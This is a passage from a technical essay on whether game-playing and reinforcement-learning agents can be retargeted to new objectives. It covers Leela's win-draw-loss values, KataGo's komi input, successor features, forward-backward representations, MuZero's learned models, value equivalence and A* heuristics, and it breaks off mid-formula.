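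Inverted Hex isolates the effect of changing the objective as well as any of these experiments, because the starting position, the legal moves and the network's input are identical to those of standard Hex. The effect is harder to isolate after a few moves, because an opponent who avoids chains places stones where an ordinary player wouldn't, and the position becomes unfamiliar as well as wrongly evaluated. Horde combines unfamiliar positions with a changed objective from the start.

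To test whether unfamiliar positions explain the old network's failure at inverted Hex, one could take positions from inverted games and have the network play on from them under the standard rule. If it played well, unfamiliar positions couldn't be the reason. The 9×9 network's 56.33% on an 11×11 board suggests that networks of this kind tolerate some novelty. In chess, the stalemate rule would allow a clean test with existing networks. The ordinary network, used in a search that scores stalemate as a win, would play against the network trained on that rule. Neither experiment appears in the papers by Soemers et al. and Tomašev et al.

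### One search with generic or specialised evaluations

Programmers of chess variant engines face the same problem and have dealt with it in two ways. One is to keep the search and train a network for a single variant. In *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse Above World Champion Level* (2019), Czech, Willig and colleagues did this for crazyhouse, in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board. Their program, CrazyAra, combines an AlphaZero-style search with a network trained for a day and a half on 569,537 human games. It beat the 2017 crazyhouse world champion four games to one and won against twelve of the thirteen programs from that year's computer championship.

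The alternative is an evaluation that works tolerably well for many games. Fairy-Stockfish reads the rules of a new variant from a configuration file and applies Stockfish's search to them. Its programmers wrote a general evaluation by hand, and Fairy-Stockfish replaces this with a learned network where one exists for the variant. According to Fairy-Stockfish's *Playing strength*, the engine usually plays at master level in variants it has never encountered, and reaches superhuman level in the major regional forms of chess, such as shogi and xiangqi, when it has a network for them. Without any retraining, then, a generic evaluation and a strong search can produce good play under new rules, and a specialised evaluation adds more strength. (User-defined variants can change the pieces, the board or the objective, so master level in most of them is no guarantee of good play in an inverted game.)

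The cost of generality is hard to read from the engines' ratings. Fairy-Stockfish is more than 100 Elo points weaker than Stockfish at ordinary chess, but its developers attribute this to the extra code for unusual pieces and rules, which makes it less than half as fast. The effect of the evaluation is clearer within Stockfish itself. When its developers replaced the handwritten evaluation with a small neural network, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* put the gain at over 80 points. That network was trained for ordinary chess, and the release notes for Stockfish 15.1 report a further gain of up to 50 points in a version of Chess960 that shuffles each side separately, after the developers added Chess960 positions to the training data. (The same release also changed the network's design.)

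A specialised network doesn't always win, either. After more training on games between engines, Czech and colleagues' program won three, drew one and lost six of ten long crazyhouse games against a version of Stockfish 10 that other programmers had adapted to the variant.

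## Learned predictions from which the objective can be swapped

A network can predict the outcome in more detail than its objective requires, and a separate formula can then score the prediction. A programmer can change the objective by changing the formula and keeping the same network. Chess and Go engines already support this for a few objectives.

### A changeable value for draws

AlphaZero's value $v$ treats a draw as half a win, so a value near zero can mean a certain draw or a wild position that either side might win. The networks of Leela Chess Zero had the same limitation until July 2019. Since then, as LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains, they have put out separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. If a draw is worth $d$ to White, the value of a position for White is

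$$V = p_{\text{win}} - p_{\text{loss}} + d\,p_{\text{draw}}.$$

The user can set $d$ before a game. According to LCZero's *Engine parameters*, 0 gives standard scoring and $-1$ gives Armageddon scoring, in which a draw counts as a win for Black. In the table, the sharp position's probabilities come from a sample output in LCZero's post, and the quiet position is made up.

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Value, standard | Value, Armageddon |
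|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.395 | 0.324 | 0.281 | 0.114 | −0.210 |
| Quiet | 0.250 | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.200 | −0.500 |

White should prefer the quiet position under standard scoring and the sharp one under Armageddon scoring. The two standard values alone are not enough to determine the preference under Armageddon scoring.

With three outcomes and a win still worth more than a loss, only the value of a draw can be adjusted. (Leela's network also estimates how many moves remain, which lets the search prefer quick wins, but the default bonus is at most 0.03.) Changing the draw value can't express the chess variant in which stalemate wins, because the network's draw probability doesn't separate stalemates from other draws. It can't express selfmate either, because the loss probability is the chance that White loses while trying to win, which is very different from the chance that White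 could force Black to give mate.

Even for draws, the setting did less than its developers hoped. LCZero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that it had little effect on which openings Leela chose. One likely reason is that the three probabilities describe games between players for whom a draw is worth half a win. A White player who had to win would take more risks, and would win, draw and lose at different rates. Another is that the setting doesn't change the move probabilities. Neither does a related feature, contempt, which adjusts the three probabilities for a difference in strength between the players. For this reason, LCZero advises people using contempt to let the search examine at least 10,000 positions.

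### Komi and score in KataGo

In Go, the player with more points wins, and White receives extra points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. Changing komi changes the win condition but not the legal moves. The neural network in the Go program KataGo takes komi as an input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo's training games drew komi at random, usually from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and in 5% of games with a standard deviation of 10. The network therefore learned to evaluate positions under a range of win conditions. The network also takes some of the rules on repeated positions and suicide as inputs, but those rules change which moves are legal.

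KataGo's network predicts the final score as well as the winner. If $x$ is a player's final lead in points, the search maximises the average of

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{x-x_0}{b},$$

where $b$ is the width of the board, $x_0$ is the lead that the network predicts at the start of the search, and $c$ sets how much the margin matters. With $c = 0.5$ on a full-size board, finishing 19 points above $x_0$ adds 0.25, while turning a loss into a win adds 2.

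KataGo's example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lets the user change the weights on winning and score, and the values of a draw and a game that ends without a result. So without retraining, KataGo can play with a different komi, aim for a larger margin, or seek or avoid draws.

In principle, the score prediction could handle a new komi too. Suppose the network predicts that Black will finish 3 points ahead, with a standard deviation of 8. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Black wins about 65% of the time. If komi rises by 6 points, the same prediction gives Black a 35% chance. But this calculation assumes that both players would make the same moves under the new komi, whereas a Black player who is behind should complicate the game. With komi as an input, the network can account for this change in play, because the players in its training games chose their moves for the komi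 they had.

These finer predictions also made training more efficient. When Wu removed the predictions of the score and of who would own each point on the board, the program needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. The added flexibility required no extra training here, presumably because the score and the ownership of points determine who wins. Predictions unrelated to the training objective might well require more.

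### Rewards as weighted features

Leela's formula for draws is a special case of a general method. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for each step as a weighted sum of features,

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w.$$

The features $\phi$ record what happened in the step, and the weights $w$ give how much each of those things is worth. For Leela, the features are a win, a draw and a loss, and the weights are 1, $d$ and $-1$. Because the weights are constants, they come out of the expectation:

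$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_t\right]^{\top}\! w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^{\top} w.$$

The vector $\psi^\pi$ contains the successor features, the discounted total of each feature that policy $\pi$ will produce. A program can learn them with the same methods it would use to learn an ordinary value function, using the features in place of rewards. For a new objective, it only has to multiply them by a new $w$.

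The idea goes back to Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993, which has one feature for every state. Its predictions form a matrix $M$ of expected discounted visits, and the values are $V = Mr$. *Reward Bases* points out that anyone who has stored $M$ can recompute the values immediately after any change in $r$.

In this version of the corridor from earlier sections, both end cells end the episode, so moving the prize changes only the reward. Two features, entering cell 0 and entering cell 10, are enough. The original objective is $w = (0,1)$ and the new one is $w = (1,0)$. The table gives the successor features for a policy that always goes right and for one that always goes left.

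| Cell and step | Always right: cell 0 | Always right: cell 10 | Always left: cell 0 | Always left: cell 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1, right | 0 | 0.430 | 0.810 | 0 |
| 4, left | 0 | 0.478 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 4, right | 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 9, left | 0 | 0.810 | 0.430 | 0 |
| 9, right | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Suppose the program has stored only the first policy's predictions. They give the old values with $w = (0,1)$, but with $w = (1,0)$ they give zero for every step except the step left from cell 1. These zeros are correct, because a walker who takes one step and then always goes right will reach cell 0 only by stepping left from cell 1. But they don't help the walker find the prize. If it breaks ties at random, it wanders from cell 4 and reaches cell 1 before cell 10 two times in three.

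Swapping $w$ thus replaces the objective, but the predictions are still based on the old policy. Even so, they work better than the old values at the leaves of a search. When the prize in cell 0 was worth only 0.5, a walker in cell 4 with the old values needed a search of depth 10 to go the right way. With the swapped predictions, depth 4 is enough, because every leaf short of the prize has a value of zero, so no leaf value favors moving back towards cell 10.

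### Choosing among stored policies

Storing predictions for several policies repairs the problem. For each action, the program finds the stored policy that would do best afterwards, and it then takes the action with the highest result:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w.$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. With both policies from the table and $w = (1,0)$, a walker in cell 4 compares 0.729 for a step left with 0.590 for a step right, and goes left. With $w = (1,1)$, which puts a prize at each end, the walker goes to the nearer prize from every cell, which neither stored policy does.

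Combining the stored policies can even produce behaviour unlike either of them. Suppose a third feature counts entries into cell 5, and each entry gives a reward of 1. Both stored policies pass through cell 5 at most once. The combined policy repeatedly steps out of cell 5 and straight back in, because at each step one of the stored policies leads back to the cell. Its discounted return from cell 4 is 5.26, the highest any policy could achieve, although the stored predictions were for a return of only 1.

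Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse than any of the stored ones, apart from a loss of at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if the predicted values are off by up to $\varepsilon$. They also bound its distance from the best possible policy for the new weights $w$. If the program has stored optimal policies for the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, then

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \varepsilon\Bigr),$$

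where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector. So the guarantee is good for objectives close to one that the program has already solved. If the corridor program has only the policy for cell 10 and gets the objective for cell 0, the bound is about 28, but no policy could lose more than 1.

In the main experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting or avoiding three kinds of objects on the way to a goal. Every 20,000 steps, a new task began and the value of each kind changed, for 250 tasks in all. The agent with successor features earned more than twice as much reward per task as one that reused old policies by an earlier method. That second agent earned about twice as much as an ordinary Q-learning agent. All three agents kept learning during each task, so the experiment measures how much stored predictions speed up learning rather than testing retargeting alone.

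In a second experiment in *Successor Features for Transfer*, a simulated two-joint arm trained on four target positions and also improved on eight others that it never trained on. However, the features were the negated distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had already supplied what the agent needed to represent the new objectives. The paper leaves open how to find features that suit objectives nobody has thought of yet. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not an exact weighted sum of the features.

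### Goals as inputs

KataGo's komi input is an example of making the goal part of the context. Universal value function approximators, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015, apply this idea to values and learn a single function $V(s,g)$ for all states and goals. For the corridor with a prize in cell $g$, the function to learn is

$$V(s,g) = 0.9^{\,|s-g|-1}.$$

A walker with this function does not depend on an old policy, since for each goal the values assume the best behaviour for that goal. (Learned heuristics for planning problems can take a goal in the same way.)

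The form of $g$ still limits the choice of objectives. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that a network trained to reach goal states can't be given an objective that assigns a reward at every step. Successor features can express, for instance, a reward at each end of the corridor and a penalty for entering cell 5, if each of those cells has a feature. Barreto and colleagues note that the two approaches overlap, because the best stored value, $\max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w$, is itself a function of the state, the action and a description of the task.

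### Forward-backward representations

Successor features with a few stored policies handle a wide range of rewards but depend on which policies are in store. Forward-backward representations, which *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced, learn a whole family of policies together with their predictions. A vector $z$ with $d$ entries serves as the label of a policy and as the description of an objective. Two networks, $F$ and $B$, approximate the expected discounted visits to each state $s'$ under policy $\pi_z$:

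$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top} z.$$

Training needs no rewards, only records of which state followed which action. When someone supplies a reward $r$, the program computes the average $z_r = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r(s)B(s)]$, where $\rho$ is the share of each state in the training data, and follows the policy labeled $z_r$.

To see why this works, multiply the predicted visits by the reward and add them up:

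$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r.$$

If $z = z_r$, $\pi_z$ maximises the right side, so it always takes the action with the highest value under its own predictions, which is the condition for an optimal policy. Each new objective has its own policy, so the corridor's row of zeros does not occur.

This holds if the approximation is exact, but in continuous environments $z$ would need infinitely many entries for that. With finitely many entries, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the outputs of $B$. The 2021 paper bounds the loss from approximation errors. The errors that matter are in the predictions for the policy that the new objective selects, at states where the new reward isn't zero.

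Touati and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, the running HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot. The networks trained on existing recordings without rewards. For the robots, the experimenters then used 10,000 sample rewards to specify a task, such as running backwards, and the program had to act without further learning or planning. Forward-backward representations reached on average 81% of the score of TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that trained on the same recordings with the task's rewards added. This is one of the clearest passes of the retargeting test so far, though the method performed noticeably worse than TD3.

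They also tried successor features with ten ways of learning $\phi$ automatically. The best reached 74%, and the others were unreliable. How well features describe a state was a poor predictor of how well they worked. In the maze, the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates describe its position perfectly, but successor features built on them failed because a weighted sum of coordinates can reward going further right or up, but not reaching one spot in the middle. On a ring of $n$ cells, by contrast, a sine and a cosine are enough to reach any cell optimally.

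These networks have to learn more than a world model, which predicts one step at a time regardless of the policy, because they summarise the long-term future for a great many policies. Touati and colleagues expect that large problems will require restricting the possible objectives. For example, if $B$ receives only the agent's position, the program can represent any reward that depends only on position and doesn't have to predict anything else.

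Researchers now often call such systems behavioural foundation models. The largest step since 2022 has been applying them to humanoid robots. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a controller whose prompt is either a reward function or a motion to imitate. Its training uses motion-capture recordings to regularise the policies, which probably makes it harder to obtain movements unlike those recordings.

Two other recent papers address the difficulty of training. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that biased value estimates can reduce a policy to imitating its data, and proposes more expressive networks for $F$ and $B$. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns state features by predicting the next state's encoding instead of estimating long-term visits. It adds a penalty that keeps the features from becoming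 too similar, and gets competitive results. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) addresses objectives that are not simple sums of rewards.

All these systems still assume fixed dynamics. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both include this assumption in their definitions of a behavioural foundation model. If a door in the maze closes after training, the stored predictions of future visits are wrong for every objective whose route went through it.

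### Revaluation experiments

Psychologists use this dependence on old dynamics to find out what a learner has stored. In the task that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes, people first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. Call them A, B, C with a reward of 10, and D, E, F with a reward of 1. In the next phase, the sequences start from the second picture and one thing has changed:

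- In reward revaluation, B still leads to C and E to F, but the rewards have swapped places. C now pays 1 and F pays 10.
- In transition revaluation, C and F keep their rewards, but B now leads to F and E leads to C.

Finally, people choose between A and D, which they haven't seen since the first phase. D is the right choice in both conditions.

A learner that stores only values still has 10 for A and 1 for D after either swap, so it chooses A both times. A learner with successor predictions has stored that A leads to B and C. After the rewards swap, it multiplies its predictions by the new rewards, gets 1 for A and 10 for D, and correctly chooses D. After the transitions swap, it still predicts C after A, so it wrongly chooses A. A learner with a full model traces A to B and B to F after the transitions swap, and it chooses correctly in both cases.

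Some versions of the experiment add choices along the way. In policy revaluation, new rewards change which later choice is best. Successor predictions for one policy fail here because they are based on the old choice, as in the corridor. A forward-backward representation would adapt because it provides a new policy for the new rewards.

| What the learner stores | New rewards, same best choices | New transitions | New rewards, new best choices |
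|---|---|---|---|
| Values | fails | fails | fails |
| Successor predictions for one policy | adapts | fails | fails |
| Forward-backward representation | adapts | fails | adapts |
| Full model, with planning | adapts | adapts | adapts |

Momennejad and colleagues ran revaluation tests on people in 2017. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people had difficulty when the transitions or the best policy changed, as expected if they relied on successor predictions. Momennejad and colleagues called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that the idea appeals to neuroscientists because simple trial-and-error learning, applied to successor predictions, can produce choices that look like planning.

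People who find new transitions harder than new rewards need not be using successor predictions, though. They might have a full model and update its transitions slowly. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares the choices of 130 people with simulations of both kinds of learner, including a model-based one with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. With those rates and the rewards of 10 and 1, this learner reverses its preference after one pass through the changed sequences when the rewards are swapped. When the transitions are swapped, it still values A at 7.3 and D at 3.7 after one pass, and it needs a second pass to reverse its preference, with A at 5.41 and D at 5.59. An experimenter who stopped after one pass would see the same choices from this learner as from one with successor predictions.

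## World models that keep only what the objective needs

In the revaluation experiments, only the learner with a full model adapts to every kind of change. But designers often train a model only to support planning for one objective, and such a model may leave out what a new objective depends on. In that case, search would produce bad plans even with a perfect evaluation function for the new objective.

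### How MuZero learns its model

MuZero is the best-known system of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a network with three parts:

- a representation function, $s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$, which turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers;
- a dynamics function, $(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, which takes a hidden state and a possible action and puts out a reward and the next hidden state;
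- a prediction function, $(\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$, which puts out move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search works much like AlphaZero's but runs on hidden states instead of board positions. To train the network, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, feeds the actions through the dynamics function for $K = 5$ steps, and reduces

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl[l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\Bigr] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

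The three terms in the sum compare the predictions with the observed reward $u$, a value target $z$ and the search's move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The predicted transitions have no target of their own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Training doesn't require a hidden state to match the real state or to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

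World models that keep only what the objective needs work very well for the objective they were trained on. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect model, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

Changing the objective is harder in MuZero than in AlphaZero, where a programmer can at least rewrite the rule that scores finished games. MuZero's search uses rewards predicted by the network, and its hidden states have no predefined meaning, so a programmer can't write a new scoring rule in terms of them. An experimenter could train a new reward output on the existing hidden states, but only if they still contain the information relevant to the new reward.

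### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines what a model can safely leave out. The Bellman update of a function $v$ under a policy $\pi$ is the right side of the Bellman equation with $v$ in place of $V^\pi$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they give the same update for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

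Suppose a walker stands at a junction with a red room to the left and a blue room to the right. The only action in either room is to leave, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The walker can also stop at the junction for an immediate reward of 0.5. With a discount of 0.9, going left or right is worth 0.9, so the walker should enter a room. A model that merges the two rooms into one state gives exactly the right value for every action and every policy.

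Now suppose the reward is 1 for leaving the red room and $-1$ for leaving the blue room. Going left is still worth 0.9, but going right is worth $-0.9$. The merged model has only one reward for leaving "the room". If the walker fits that reward to equal experience of both rooms, it is 0, and the walker stops at the junction for a reward of 0.5. Changing the fitted reward wouldn't help, because left and right would still tie. Deeper search can't break the tie, and neither can a better evaluation, because the evaluation takes the merged state as input. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that a state sufficient for ranking one policy's actions may be insufficient for optimizing a different objective.

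The merged model would still be exact under some other objectives, such as a reward of 5 for leaving in both rooms, or 0.1 in both. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is value equivalent for some functions, it is also value equivalent for all their weighted sums, so it can be wrong only for value functions outside that set.

A value-equivalent model can also keep every state but get the dynamics wrong. In the original corridor, a step right from cell 5 leads to cell 6, which has a value of 0.729. A model could instead predict that this step leads to cell 9 with probability 0.56 and to cell 0 otherwise. The average value is still 0.729, so planning for the old prize is unaffected. If the prize moves to cell 0, however, the model gives the step right from cell 5 a 44% chance of reaching it immediately. That makes the step worth 0.660, slightly more than the 0.656 for walking left. A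 walker who plans with this model steps right, actually lands in cell 6, steps back to cell 5, and repeats this forever.

The model has this freedom because one value function gives only one equation for each step's outcome, while eleven possible destinations have ten independent probabilities. Each further independent value function adds an equation. Grimm and colleagues show that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the class of equivalent models shrinks until it contains only the true model. Training for one objective therefore doesn't force a model towards the truth as training for many sufficiently different objectives would. This fits Millidge's claim that nothing in training on a single reward encourages a system to keep information irrelevant to that reward.

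Grimm and colleagues see the freedom as an advantage because a network with limited capacity can devote it to what matters for planning. They prove that fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can miss a value-equivalent model that the network could represent. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extends the idea and uses it to interpret MuZero's training objective.

### MuZero's model away from its own policy

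Even for the original reward, MuZero's model is less accurate than the theory might suggest. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He and colleagues trained 30 agents on pole balancing, 30 on lunar landing and 20 on *Breakout*, then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. When an agent followed its own policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (ten steps for the two simpler tasks and five for *Breakout*).

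They then tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in pole balancing and four in the other two tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in pole balancing and lunar landing. If a model underrates a good policy, searching more deeply with that model won't find the policy.

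These results are discouraging for replanning because a new objective may require those unlikely actions, but He and colleagues didn't test a change of objective.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, did change it, in an experiment much like reward revaluation. An agent first learns a task with two end points that pay 4 and 2. The 4 then drops to 1, and the agent trains for a while close to that end point, with no way to leave the area. Finally it trains on the whole task, with regular tests of whether it now heads for the other end point from the middle. The regret is the number of training steps in this last phase, weighted by the share of test runs that still fail. An ideal planner would have a regret of 0.

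On a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, MuZero's regret was 2,240 at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for an algorithm with no model. So MuZero's model was useful after the change, but MuZero still needed new experience to act on a reward it had already had the chance to learn about.

A simpler experiment in a small grid suggests why. Van Seijen and colleagues compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead. The two- and five-step predictions assume that the agent keeps following its current policy. After the reward changed, the models' regrets were 1,680, 24,870 and 34,770, respectively. The five-step model would have done about as well starting from scratch, with a regret of 34,510. MuZero's value targets and move probabilities depend on the old policy in a similar way, although its model differs from these multi-step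 models by taking each action as an input.

### Models that predict observations

An alternative is to train the model to predict what the agent will see. In the junction example, a model that had to predict the colour of the next room couldn't merge the two rooms. But it would also have to predict details such as the wallpaper. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that earlier models of this kind used most of their capacity on detail that might be irrelevant.

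*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) added a requirement to MuZero that it also predict its observations. On unfamiliar levels of 16 video games, where the rewards worked as before, learning to reconstruct the image raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.57. Two related methods that predict encodings of future observations, rather than the pixels, raised it to 0.63 and 0.64. In one game, the ordinary hidden state kept the character's exact position only for the present moment, while the version with image reconstruction could still predict it several steps ahead.

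The benefit disappeared when the rewards changed. In simulated tasks for a robot arm, agents trained on ten tasks without image reconstruction succeeded in 26.5% of attempts at unseen tasks, compared with 25.0% for agents trained with it. After training on 45 tasks, the figures were 17.7% and 18.5%. Anand and colleagues suggest that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks, but that the agents could also have struggled because their data came mostly from the old tasks and they had to work out the new reward.

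That last problem makes this weak evidence about the models. The agents kept their old values and move probabilities, and the search didn't have the new reward function, so even a perfect model might not have helped much. A better test would keep each model fixed, score its predicted outcomes by the new objective, and compare the resulting plans. Planners that use an image of the goal as their objective already work this way.

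### Do capable agents need an accurate model?

If a system can already pursue many goals, it may need an accurate model whatever its training. The term "world model" is loose enough that, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a precise version of this. By a world model they mean an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the environment's transition probabilities with a bounded error. They assume the following:

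- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its dynamics don't change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the state fully, receives a goal as input, and chooses its actions without randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as taking a certain action now or eventually reaching a certain state, or a choice between several such sequences.
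- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The agent's choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability $P$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.25 for goals of depth 10 and 0.07 for depth 100.

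The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a step succeeds half the time and the agent has to try it ten times. The agent can bet on at most $k$ successes or on more than $k$, and its first action shows which bet it chose. A good agent bets on "more" when $k$ is 4 or less and on "at most" when $k$ is 5 or more, so the point where it switches shows that about half the attempts succeed. The procedure needs only these choices, not the agent's weights.

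Richens and colleagues tried a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

None of this applies to an agent with one fixed goal. In the corridor, always stepping right is optimal whether or not the floor is slippery, so we can't infer from the policy which it is. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can likewise be optimal without having learned any transition probabilities. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study agents between these extremes in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They prove that an agent that reliably achieves a restricted set of intended outcomes must contain a partial model covering the actions that lead to those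 outcomes.

The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but Richens and colleagues stress that the agent need not plan with it. An experimenter could extract the model and give it to a separate planner with a new objective, reusing the agent's knowledge without finding a goal inside it. The extraction procedure works by giving the agent different goals, so it can't be applied to AlphaZero and MuZero, which don't take goals as inputs.

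Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions and challenged another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and to environments they can't fully observe. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to requiring competence at every goal. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and its choices depend only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it fails more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. Richens and colleagues' theorem still holds for any fixed depth, but such an agent can't satisfy its assumptions at every depth.

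Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. With $\delta = 0.01$ and depth 100, their bound for a transition with probability 0.5 is 0.008, compared with 0.07 from the original theorem. However, certification requires a good estimate of the true probability beforehand, for instance from a simulator.

They also tested what happens outside the certified part of a model. Their agent learned a 625-state maze from limited experience and planned routes with A*, a standard search algorithm. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent took nearly optimal routes to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops, even though it used the same model and search.

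## Goal-specific and goal-independent heuristics in classical planning

Even with a perfect world model, a planner has more possible plans than it can check, so it needs a way to decide which states to examine first. In classical planning, the model is exact because a person writes it down. If such a planner does badly after its goal changes, the cause must be the search or its heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost to the goal.

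*Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) defines a planning problem by four lists: the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the facts that are true at the start, and the facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, facts that it makes true, and facts that it deletes. The user supplies all four lists at run time and can change the goal by replacing only the last one. The same code has to handle stacks of blocks, parcel deliveries and sliding-tile puzzles.

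### A* and its heuristic

The standard way to search with a heuristic is the A* algorithm, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. A* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet expanded, meaning that it hasn't yet looked at where they lead. It repeatedly takes the state $n$ with the smallest

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

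where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from $n$ to the goal. If $n$ satisfies the goal, A* stops. Otherwise it expands $n$ and adds the states that follow from it to the list. If $h$ never overestimates, the path that A* returns is the cheapest one. Researchers call such a heuristic admissible.

If every step costs 1, a perfect heuristic is the negative of the optimal value function, so it can go out of date in the same way when the goal changes. Suppose the walker in the corridor starts in cell 4 and the goal is cell 0. A* expands four cells before reaching the goal if $h$ gives the correct distances to cell 0. If $h = 0$ everywhere, it searches in both directions and expands seven. If $h$ still gives distances to cell 10, the old goal, it expands ten, because it searches every cell on the right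 before trying the left.

The out-of-date heuristic is worse than none, but A* still finds the goal because it checks each state against the new goal and continues until one passes. The fixed-depth search in the earlier example, by contrast, settled at the wrong end of the corridor. In a large problem, the time A* wastes may still be as bad as a failure.

Any useful estimate depends on the goal, but the procedure that computes it may not. For road routes, Hart and colleagues suggest using the airline distance, which is never longer than the distance by road. A program can compute it from the coordinates of any two cities, so the same procedure works for every destination. A table of exact road distances to Seattle would guide a search for routes to Seattle better, but a different destination would require a new table.

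### Ignoring what actions undo

Airline distance is the solution to an easier problem, in which cars can fly. General planners construct easier problems automatically, often by ignoring everything that actions delete. Once a fact becomes true in this relaxed problem, it stays true. Bonet and Geffner estimate the cost of making a fact $p$ true from state $s$ as

$$c_s(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \text{ is true in } s,\\ \min_a \bigl(1 + \sum_{q \in \text{pre}(a)} c_s(q)\bigr) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

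where the minimum is over the actions $a$ that make $p$ true and $\text{pre}(a)$ is the set of preconditions of $a$. The additive heuristic is then the sum over the facts in the goal $G$:

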